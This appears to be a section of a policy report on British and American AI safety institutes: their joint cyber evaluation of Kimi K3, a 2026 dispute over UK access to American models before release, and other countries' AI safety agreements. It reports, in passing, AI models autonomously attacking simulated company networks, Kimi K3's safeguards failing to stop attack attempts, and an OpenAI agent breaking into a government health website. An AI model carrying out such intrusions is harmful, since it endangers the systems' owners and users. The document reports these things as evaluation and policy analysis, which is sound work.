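The institutes' next joint evaluation came in July 2026, nineteen months after the one of o1. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the institutes published a preliminary assessment of its cyber capabilities a week later.

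In 2024 the institutes labelled every result as American or British, but the Kimi K3 assessment has one set of results under both names, and UK AISI and CAISI do not say who ran which test. CAISI supplied the charts. The simulated company network probably came from UK AISI, since it had reported on two such simulations of its own earlier in the year. If so, the institutes combined their tools into one evaluation, which they had not done in their 2024 cyber tests.

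One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2 at 24% but well below the leading American models. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

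In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems without help once someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

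These results are preliminary too. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institutes had also switched off the safeguards of the closed American models to measure their maximum capability, so ordinary users would get less help from those models than the testers did.

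### Which promises have the institutes kept?

Only part of the institutes' joint work is public, and less of it has been since the American centre stopped publishing. The verdicts below are therefore about the public evidence of what the institutes have delivered.

The joint testing exercise is the easiest promise to judge. The governments had announced an exercise on a publicly accessible model. In 2024 the institutes went further than the memorandum's published summary in one way, by testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release, but strictly speaking those models were not yet publicly accessible. Kimi K3 was clearly public when the institutes tested it. They had also tested an open model in late 2024, in a pilot with other countries.

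Staff exchanges are the hardest to confirm. UK AISI's announcement of the memorandum described it as enabling "expert talent transfers", but no title in its list of posts mentions one. This is weak evidence that none took place, since an institute might well not write a post about a few secondments. In any case, the governments had only intended to explore the idea.

| Promise in the published summary | Verdict | Public evidence |
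|---|---|---|
| A shared approach to evaluations | Partly met | Both used Inspect in 2024, but with mostly separate tasks; Kimi K3 has one common set of results |
| At least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model | Met | Kimi K3 in July 2026, after two joint evaluations of unreleased models in 2024 |
| Joint technical research | Partly met | Two joint technical reports in 2024, both about evaluations of particular models |
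| Exploring staff exchanges | Unclear | No post title on UK AISI's blog mentions an exchange |
| Sharing information across their activities | Partly met | UK AISI shared its Claude results in June 2024; the extent of later sharing is unknown |
| Similar partnerships with other countries | Met, at least by Britain | UK AISI announced work with Canada in 2024 and with Australia and Germany in 2026 |
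| Work with others on international standards | Partly met | Meetings of the International Network on best practice, which is a step short of a formal standard |

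## Did the partnership survive the change in American policy?

The British and American institutes kept working together after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and they published their assessment of Kimi K3 eighteen months into his second term. Britain's early access to American models was less secure. In September 2026, according to press reports, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The published summary of the 2024 memorandum includes no British right to object to such a request, but the White House seems to have dropped it in October after British lobbying.

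### New names and new mandates

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. His administration wanted to remove obstacles to American developers and was suspicious of the word "safety". A government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, now describes his executive orders as running "from clearing barriers in January 2025 to frontier security in 2026". The American institute had to find a role in both efforts.

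The British institute changed its name first. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that "security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Much of this described what UK AISI already did, since it had tested models for cyber and biological risks with the Americans the year before. The new name may also have made the institute easier to defend in Washington.

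The American change in June 2025 went further. When Lutnick announced the new name, he complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and it would also examine models from rival countries. Edwards (2026) explains in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI became the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and research.

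The effect on the partnership with Britain was mixed. Both institutes now described their work in terms of national security, so they had at least as much reason as before to compare results on weapons and cyber attacks. But CAISI was also supposed to help American companies and protect them from foreign rules. If British testers found something that embarrassed an American developer, CAISI might have to choose between its security work and its support for the company.

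CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 strategy, according to Edwards. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships continued under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often removed or reduced safeguards so that testers could measure a model's capabilities.

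The agreements also allowed classified testing and the participation of evaluators from other federal agencies. This probably gave the United States a better view of the most dangerous capabilities. It may also have made cooperation with Britain harder, because American staff cannot freely share classified results with foreign colleagues.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

For a few months, the two governments seemed ready to strengthen the partnership. On 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, they signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding published by the White House that covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The governments intended CAISI and UK AISI to work more closely together to promote secure AI innovation. The institutes would work on best practice in measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced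 models, and exchange staff.

This was stronger on staff exchanges than the 2024 summary, in which the institutes had only intended to explore the idea. It was weaker on testing, because the governments did not commit the institutes to another joint exercise or promise either of them access to companies' models. The emphasis on innovation also matched CAISI's new mandate better than the language of the Bletchley summit would have.

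The governments had tied the deal to progress on a wider trade agreement, and the Americans suspended it in December 2025. Press reports attributed the suspension to disagreements over trade, including Britain's tax on large digital companies and its food standards, which were unrelated to testing AI models. The Kimi K3 assessment seven months later suggests that the institutes' staff could cooperate without the deal, and neither government seems to have invoked it during the dispute over access in 2026.

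### How Washington came to go first

The policy behind that dispute dates back to at least June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the order provides for a "voluntary" preview in which the US government sees certain models before any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models qualify. Britain was presumably among the partners that would have to wait, although outsiders cannot tell for how long or for which models.

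The export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days after the White House published the order. Anthropic announced them on 12 June and cut off every customer to be sure of complying, as Turner reports in an article on the protests that followed. Four days later, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). So the restrictions hurt British customers more than British testers, at least at first.

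Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations on 30 June and re-released Fable 5 the next day, after strengthening its protections. By then the restrictions had damaged allies' confidence. More than 100 American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter against them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. In July, the Commons science committee warned that even an ally could cut Britain off from critical technology (MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026)).

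In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). One was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cyber security policy and made the request about British testers three months later. The June request does not seem to have kept UK AISI from accessing GPT-5.6, since OpenAI's technical document for the model lists weaknesses that the institute found.

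In August, administration officials met technology executives to agree on a security review for models before release. It would apply only to "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private (TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026)). The same month, CNBC reported that the government was deciding which organisations could join the companies' restricted access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources disagreed (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

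The partnership still looked sound to some observers. An interviewee in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article published that August by the Washington think tank CEPA, called it "very robust". He attributed this to Britain's membership of Five Eyes, its intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### The access dispute, day by day

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and made it available only to "a set of U.S. organizations", which did not include UK AISI. In its announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including some abroad, but did not explain why British testers had to wait.

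On 9 September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* followed up a Financial Times report and said it was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of pre-release testing. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the week before. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the Financial Times report, added that some officials in London suspected, without confirmation, that Anthropic had acted on an American request.

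That month, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, also wrote to a parliamentary committee. He acknowledged that UK AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 and, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, passed on Anthropic's assurance that no organisation outside the United States had it. He said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra. The letter is the best evidence on access to Mythos 5.1 because a named official with direct knowledge signed it.

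On 22 September, Andy Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York, during a trip on which he promoted UK AISI as a leader in AI safety. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review. Politico cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Politico also reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint.

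On 25 September, a British official, again unnamed, confirmed the Politico report to Bloomberg. In a public statement quoted in Bloomberg's article in Business Standard, the government said the institute continued to work closely with the US government and with companies "including OpenAI and Anthropic", but neither confirmed nor denied that there had been a request. British officials also played down the likely effect.

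Some coverage made the dispute sound more final than Politico had. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that the institute "won't be granted access" to the companies' new models, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Politico had described a delay until American officials finished their review. Opus 5.5 and the two new OpenAI models had been on the market for two days when Politico's article appeared, so the time for UK AISI to test them before release had already passed. Neither company had replied to Kelly.

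On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give Britain early access. According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the newspaper credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and listed Google DeepMind's models among those to which UK AISI would regain access, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Representatives of Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Other outlets soon carried the news, but LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeated the Telegraph's account without independently confirming it.

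On 12 October, Narayan confirmed in a London speech that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that Britain had been working with the US government to "retain" early access, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The word "retain" suggests that Britain had not lost this access. Reuters noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

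### What is known about each model

Narayan's announcement was weaker evidence of a reversal than many headlines implied. It concerned Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, while the request that Politico described had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had also announced Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google, so the tests Narayan described were taking place after the announcement, though many people could not yet use the model. Narayan did not say whether the institute now had Mythos 5.1.

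| Model | Did UK AISI test it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | De Zoete's letter to a parliamentary committee |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | De Zoete's letter; a Cabinet Office spokesperson |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Not known | No public statement from the institute or the companies |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tests under way on 12 October, after its announcement | Narayan's speech |
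| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested by 1 December; timing relative to release unclear | UK AISI's own account |

The most recent evidence is more encouraging for Britain, at least regarding OpenAI. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Both completed its hardest simulated cyber attack, on a company network that had taken the institute five months to build, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over five hours. The institute tested the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, a level of access that an ordinary customer could not have arranged. It planned to run the same test on other companies' models, but that does not show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its most capable ones.

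### How long did the interruption last?

Politico published its article on 24 September and the Telegraph published its own seventeen days later, on 11 October. Neither date is known to be when the White House acted.

The request probably predates the first report of it. The official who spoke to Politico described US review as the existing policy for "every new frontier model", and Butcher presents the request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. If he is right, the hold was already in effect on 1 September and had lasted at least 40 days when the Telegraph reported that it had ended. But Anthropic has not confirmed that the request was the reason, and it may have had other reasons to start with American customers.

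However, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. American officials may have finished reviewing Astra by then, in which case sharing it with Britain would have been consistent with the policy. OpenAI may instead have given the institute access before the White House made its request, or the two companies may have understood the request differently. No public evidence shows which of these happened.

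The end date is just as uncertain. The Telegraph reported a reversal that could have happened some days earlier, and the White House has not published either decision. The interruption may have affected only one model. Mythos 5.1 is the only one that anyone has confirmed on the record was withheld from UK AISI.

### The case for an American review first

The American official's simplest argument was that these are American companies, but that alone doesn't explain much, since the companies had been lending their models to Britain for more than two years. The better argument was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners.

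Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software. The first government to use it can find and repair the flaws in its own systems, but until it does, anyone else with the model can find them too. Sharing the model with British testers would add to the risk, even though they would have no wish to attack an American hospital, because each additional organisation with access gives thieves another target. A model that leaks before the repairs are finished could do a great deal of harm. The worry was easier to understand that month because Australia had just disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website.

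The risk of theft is real, but UK AISI is not obviously the weak point. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model from UK AISI removes only a small part of the danger. The administration's review also excludes open-weight models, which an adversary can download.

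The British government replied that these risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". It used almost the same words about Mythos 5.1 in early September and again after the Politico report. De Zoete made the more practical point that the institute's "trusted relationships" with companies let it test models that represent big jumps in capability. Britain could also have argued that American users benefit from its work, because UK AISI has repeatedly found weaknesses that American developers then had the chance to fix. It is odd for the United States to turn away a second team of testers with a much larger budget than its own.

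The two positions are compatible if the American review is short. A week's head start would let officials in Washington protect their most important systems and still leave British testers time to work before the launch. But a company may not want to wait for a second government. If it launches as soon as the Americans finish, British testers lose their chance to test before release, even without a formal refusal. So the British had good reason to object to the request even if they accepted that the Americans should go first.

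Britain also couldn't easily rely on the American results instead. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, pointed out that neither the administration's testing framework nor its evaluations are public (AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*). The Americans could still share findings privately, which would be a sensible use of the memorandum, but there is no public evidence of whether they did so for Mythos 5.1.

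### The American institute in November 2026

By the time of the dispute, UK AISI's American partner was small and lacked stable leadership. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a "tiny" body with $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, and no permanent director. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent agency, was acting director.

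The institute had also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had suddenly stopped. The Kimi K3 assessment, published in July, may have been among the last. Staff may have continued testing models and talking to British colleagues, but people outside government now have to rely on what the British publish to know whether the partnership is still producing results.

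Two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics worried that political staff might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute, so the details of this arrangement come mostly from the two unnamed officials.

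The new reporting line was part of a wider reorganisation. In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI work, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal research organisation, told the Associated Press that these appointments frame AI safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy.

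Having American security officials in charge could help or hurt Britain. The two countries' intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets for decades, so a security official may be comfortable sharing a sensitive result with London. But the same official may be less interested in building common testing methods or publishing anything that researchers elsewhere could check. The officials now in charge also have many other responsibilities, whereas the memorandum was between two technical institutes whose staff could get to know one another.

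British and American leaders had moved further apart on the risks. At the end of November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that UK AISI believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control them, and he planned to make the subject the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump had dismissed the need for international guardrails. The institutes can still run a cyber test together, but they seem less likely to agree on which results should lead a government to act.

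### What Britain's access depended on

Companies gave UK AISI its early access to models. A year before the dispute, Narayan (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the institute tested models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested more than 30 since November 2023. This arrangement works as long as a company wants to cooperate and its own government doesn't object. In 2026, the US government objected and went directly to the companies.

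Press reports called the White House's action a request, an order or a ban. Politico's account supports only "request", which a company can in principle refuse. But both companies had strong reasons to comply even without being forced. Anthropic had lost its foreign customers overnight in June when the government used its export powers, and both needed the administration's goodwill for later launches.

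The memorandum could not help Britain with this. Its published summary does not promise access to companies' models or require consultation before that access is restricted, and an MoU would not normally make either commitment binding. The unpublished text might include a duty to consult, but neither government mentioned one publicly during the dispute, when Britain would have had good reason to.

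The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which has no part in the published memorandum. The American institute that had agreed to work with UK AISI did not make the decision. Good relations between testers in London and Washington were therefore of limited use, since the American testers could not have granted an exception. British ministers needed to raise the matter with the White House.

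That seems to have worked. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III with bringing ministers and technology executives together, but the institutes could not easily write such an event into their next agreement as a procedure. When Bloomberg asked him how durable the result was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was still "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models.

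A British law requiring tests before release would not have completely solved the problem. Parliament could forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but the company might then sell it elsewhere, or American export rules might prevent it from handing the model over. Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain anyway. Such a law would have more force against a company that badly wanted British customers and had its own government's permission to serve them.

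Narayan's longer-term answer was for Britain to develop more of the technology itself. The minister who spoke in the House of Lords in June put the government's investment at £1.6 billion, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. Stronger companies could give Britain leverage in later talks with Washington, but they would do little to help UK AISI in the meantime, because the models it most needs to test still belong to American developers.

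## What do the other bilateral agreements contain?

Britain began looking for other partners well before its dispute with Washington. By November 2026 it had agreements covering AI safety with Canada, Singapore, Australia, Japan, Germany and Norway, and some of these countries also had agreements with one another. The parties mostly promise to share information and improve their evaluations, much as Britain and the United States did in 2024. The published versions contain no firm promise to test a model jointly. The governments have announced the renewal of only the agreement between Britain and Canada.

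### Britain and the "middle powers"

In late April 2026, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, told reporters that Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the aim was to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. Kendall said other countries had become interested in learning from UK AISI's experience after it evaluated Claude Mythos that month and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses.

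Britain will probably give these partners more technical help than it receives, at least at first. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists about 200 staff at UK AISI in March 2026 and about 30 at the Japanese institute. But if other institutes adopt British methods, UK AISI can use their results more easily, and British proposals will have more support when countries negotiate international standards.

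Kendall also said that nobody should see this work as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. The published texts support her, since none of them restricts cooperation with Washington. In the first agreement with Canada, the British and Canadian institutes planned research with their American counterpart. The British and German governments explicitly allowed for each country's work with other partners.

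It is harder to know whether officials in Washington saw it the same way, but there is no public evidence that these agreements prompted the White House's request, five months later, to withhold new models from UK AISI. The middle powers could share tests and researchers, but this would not make up for losing access to American models.

### The agreements compared

A dash in the table means that the published text or summary does not mention the subject. Some of the full texts are not public and may contain more.

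| Date | Parties | Form | Information sharing | Joint or coordinated testing | Staff exchange | Standards | Security channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | UK and Canada | Statement of partnership | Expertise on testing | – | Exchanges and secondments | Regular exchange of information | – |
| 6 November 2024 | UK and Singapore | Memorandum of cooperation | Between the institutes | Joint development of testing frameworks | – | Joint work on international standards | – |
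| 25 May 2026 | UK and Australia | MoU | Capabilities, risks and testing practice | – | Possible | International best practice for testing | – |
| 14 June 2026 | UK and Japan | Partnership signed by prime ministers | General cooperation on the science of evaluation | – | – | For critical technologies in general | Separate cyber partnership |
| 2026 | UK and Germany | Joint statement | Best practice in evaluation | – | "Exchanges of knowledge and expertise" | – | Interior ministry takes part |
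| 8 July 2026 | Canada and South Korea | MoU between institutes | Risks, methods, tools and evaluations | Will explore developing testing tools | – | Standards for evaluating frontier AI | – |
| 17 July 2026 | France and Germany | Conclusions of a ministerial council | Best practice | – | "Exchanges of knowledge and expertise" | – | – |
| 13 October 2026 | UK and Canada (renewal) | Government announcement | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods | Will explore coordinated evaluations | Will explore | Interoperable security standards | Five Eyes |
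| 12 November 2026 | UK and Norway | Joint statement of intent | Will explore | – | – | Will explore | National cyber security agencies |

### What the governments copied from the UK–US memorandum

Most of the later agreements repeat some version of the UK–US list, which covers shared evaluation methods, a joint test, research, staff exchanges and information sharing. All of them include information sharing and some form of cooperation on evaluation methods. Research commitments are also common, but they range from joint studies with Australia to only aligning research priorities with Germany.

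The promise of a joint test, the easiest of these promises to check, has almost disappeared. The nearest equivalent in 2024 was the UK's agreement with Singapore. According to *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the institutes would develop testing frameworks together, which they could do without ever running them on the same model. Britain and Canada now intend to explore "coordinated" evaluations, which could mean as little as agreeing not to duplicate each other's work.

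One likely reason is that several of Britain's partners had hardly any staff to run a joint test. Canada had yet to announce the details of its institute when it made its first agreement with Britain, and the Australian Government described its own as "currently being established" on the day it signed. Germany's National Security Council had only just decided to create an institute in June 2026, as Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026) reported. Such agreements can still be useful, because a new institute that has not yet chosen its software or written its tests can adopt a common approach more easily than one that would have to replace its own. Institutes can also take part in joint tests through the International Network, so they have less need to make a separate promise to each partner.

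Singapore was a more experienced partner. The two countries' institutes were already working together on research, standards and safety testing, and their governments agreed to set out how they would handle information sharing and intellectual property. The published versions of the other agreements do not mention intellectual property in connection with the institutes' work. It matters once two institutes write a test together, because they need to know who owns the code, whether either can publish it, and whether a company may use it to prepare its model for the next evaluation.

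Commitments to exchange staff are common but vague. In the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the two governments say they will "build capability through exchanges of knowledge and expertise". This could cover anything from an afternoon's video call to a six-month secondment. The Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) used identical wording for the French and German institutes, so German officials may have worked from a common draft.

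The British and Australian governments also describe their agreement differently. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced that the MoU would "open the door" to staff exchanges and emphasised the use of AI in cyber attacks. The Australian overview lists three aims: sharing information, conducting joint research and supporting the International Network. It mentions neither staff exchanges nor cyber attacks. The accounts are compatible, but they suggest that staff exchanges were a possibility the British chose to advertise rather than a central part of the deal.

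### More attention to cyber attacks

Cyber risk is much more prominent in Britain's 2026 agreements than in those of 2024. The first agreement with Canada concerned AI safety in general, and Singapore's announcement treated cyber security as a separate area of cooperation with Britain. Under the 2026 agreements, the British and Australian institutes intend to track how advanced models could help both attackers and defenders. Germany and Britain single out the implications of advanced AI for cyber security, and Norway and Britain intend to involve their national cyber security agencies.

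UK AISI's own findings help explain the change. Kendall linked the interest from abroad to the institute's evaluation of Mythos, and the British announcement of the Australian MoU cited new research showing that AI models' cyber abilities were improving faster than ever. Cyber security is also an easy place for governments to start, because they already have agencies that warn one another about software flaws. Few have an equivalent arrangement for reporting that a model tried to evade human control.

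The agreement with Norway has the clearest practical link between the institutes' work and these agencies. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UK AISI and AI Norway, a government body, would share best practice in security, testing and evaluation. Where this concerns cyber security, they would work through Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its Norwegian counterpart, the NSM. If a British evaluation showed that a model could exploit a certain kind of software, the NSM could warn Norwegian companies that use that software, so AI Norway would not have to build its own contacts with them first.

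The Canadian and South Korean institutes paid particular attention to synthetic content, meaning text, images or other material that AI has generated or significantly altered. They also want common standards for evaluating frontier models and intend to consider new safeguards and oversight tools, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026).

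### Agreements without Britain

The Canadian and Korean institutes, not ministers, are the parties to their MoU. Perhaps for that reason, it covers the institutes' daily work in some detail. They will exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, and consult regularly to decide what to work on next. Myuhng-Joo Kim, who runs the Korean institute, described the institute as a "sherpa" and not a regulator. Neither institute promised to lend the other staff or to test a particular model together.

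The Korean institute also has an MoU with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. In Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Official Visit by Prime Minister and Minister for Finance Lawrence Wong* (2025), the two countries' leaders promised to implement it "to advance the science of AI safety", but gave no details of the planned work. The MoU was one of eight agreements they listed under a new strategic partnership. In July 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a consultative body to implement a broader MoU on digital cooperation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *South Korea Singapore memorandum of understanding on digital cooperation* (2026). That body may eventually discuss AI safety as well.

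In July 2026, France and Germany promised that France's institute, INESIA, would share best practice with its German counterpart and that both countries would contribute to European work on AI safety. The promise was part of a long set of conclusions that also covered satellites, energy and European finance. Germany had made a separate declaration on AI with Canada in February, after the two countries formed a Digital Alliance in December 2025. The AI Governance Tracker's *Canada-Germany Joint Declaration of Intent on Artificial Intelligence* shows that they were mainly interested in "secure, resilient and sovereign" AI. AI safety was only one of the Digital Alliance's potential areas of cooperation, along with computing infrastructure, industrial AI and attracting talent.

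As an EU member, Germany must also take account of the EU AI Office. When Germany and Britain issued their joint statement, Karsten Wildberger, the German digital minister, said the cooperation was "open by design" and reflected the powers that the EU AI Act gives the Office. Germany can share its institute's evaluation methods with Britain, but it cannot promise British testers access to information that only the Office has. Britain's agreements with Canada, Australia and Japan do not have this complication.

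Britain's cooperation with France seems to consist mainly of meetings between researchers. UK AISI and INESIA have committed to further technical workshops on frontier AI, according to the UK government's *UK and France partner on navigation systems to protect critical infrastructure*. Before that, ministers planned to announce a partnership between UK AISI and Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, Turner reported in the technology publication Digit. Kendall named France first among the middle powers, but the two countries do not seem to have published a memorandum like the one between Britain and Australia.

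Japan has also worked with other institutes without signing many formal agreements. Its institute's March 2026 report describes exchanges of views with officials and experts from Britain, the United States, the European Commission, Kenya, Malaysia and several other places. The only memorandum in the report's chapter on international cooperation is with Anthropic, signed in October 2025. The institute has also taken part in work that is more concrete than most of what governments promise in their memoranda. In January 2026 it joined Singapore's red-teaming challenge, in which participants attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and brought private Japanese security companies with it.

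In June 2026, Japan and Britain put their institutes' cooperation in writing. The *Japan-UK Frontier Technology Partnership* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) has one sentence on the institutes and also covers quantum computing, space and the decommissioning of nuclear plants. The governments intend the institutes to deepen their work on the science of evaluation through the International Network, and have not created a separate programme for it. They also agreed to establish a high-level dialogue on AI, which could matter more if ministers used it to settle problems that the institutes cannot.

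None of these agreements involves India, although the heads of the institutes met there in February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit.

### How much the wording matters

The Norwegian statement has some of the weakest wording of these agreements. The two ministers "committed to explore collaboration" in six "potential areas", including AI safety, defence, computing infrastructure and support for research. They made any cooperation subject to available resources and stated that they were creating no legal rights or obligations. A few meetings between officials would fulfil this commitment, even if no further action followed.

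The British and German governments used firmer wording, saying that they "will share best practice" and "will maintain close dialogue". These promises are hardly easier to check, because neither requires a particular result by a particular date. A promise to explore a joint test of one public model by June would be more tentative but more useful, since anyone could ask in July what had come of it.

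Firm wording has not reliably led to visible work either. The British and American institutes said only that they intended to run a joint test, but they have published three joint evaluations. In 2024 Britain and Canada said they "will put measures in place" for secondments, but two years later they were still exploring the idea.

### What happened between Britain and Canada?

The first UK–Canada agreement, on 20 May 2024, was in some ways more ambitious than the UK–US memorandum. In a statement the UK government published that day, the two countries promised ways to share expertise on testing and to choose subjects for joint research. They would also arrange professional exchanges and secondments, which the British summary called a new initiative. They planned to work towards a full MoU on AI safety once Canada had decided more about its institute.

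The most concrete promise was that UK AISI would share computing power with the Canadian institute for their joint research. It would draw on its own allocation from the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facilities for AI, to which it had priority access. This could have helped a new institute greatly, because researchers need powerful computers to run large models and repeat tests many times. The two countries had already laid some of the groundwork in January 2024, in a separate memorandum on access to computing power (the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024)).

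The two institutes also intended to work with the American one on "systemic" AI safety, which concerns the parts of society that use AI. For example, a test of a medical model might measure how often it misdiagnoses patients, while systemic research could examine whether a hospital would notice the mistakes and could keep treating patients if the model stopped working. The governments also expected their institutes to help produce future international reports on AI risk, and they would regularly exchange information on standards.

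There is little public evidence of what came of these plans. Both countries had promised to develop an international network, and the International Network began work in November 2024, though other governments also helped create it. In June 2026 Britain and Canada joined other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance in urging organisations to act on the growing cyber risk from AI. That appeal came from the alliance's cyber security partnership, however, and the two institutes may not have been involved.

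The best evidence is the Cabinet Office's announcement of the renewal, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), because a government renewing a partnership has good reason to mention its successes. The announcement names no joint evaluation, research paper or secondment that the institutes have completed, and it does not mention the shared computing allocation or the research with the American institute. It traces the partnership back to the 2024 agreement and to a broader growth and innovation partnership signed in 2025, but does not mention the MoU on AI safety that the governments had planned. The institutes may have done useful work in private, but their governments would probably not still speak of "exploring staff exchanges" if the institutes already had a successful secondment scheme.

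| 2024 promise | What the 2026 renewal says about it |
|---|---|
| Arrange exchanges and secondments | The governments will explore staff exchanges |
| Share UK AISI's computing allocation | No mention |
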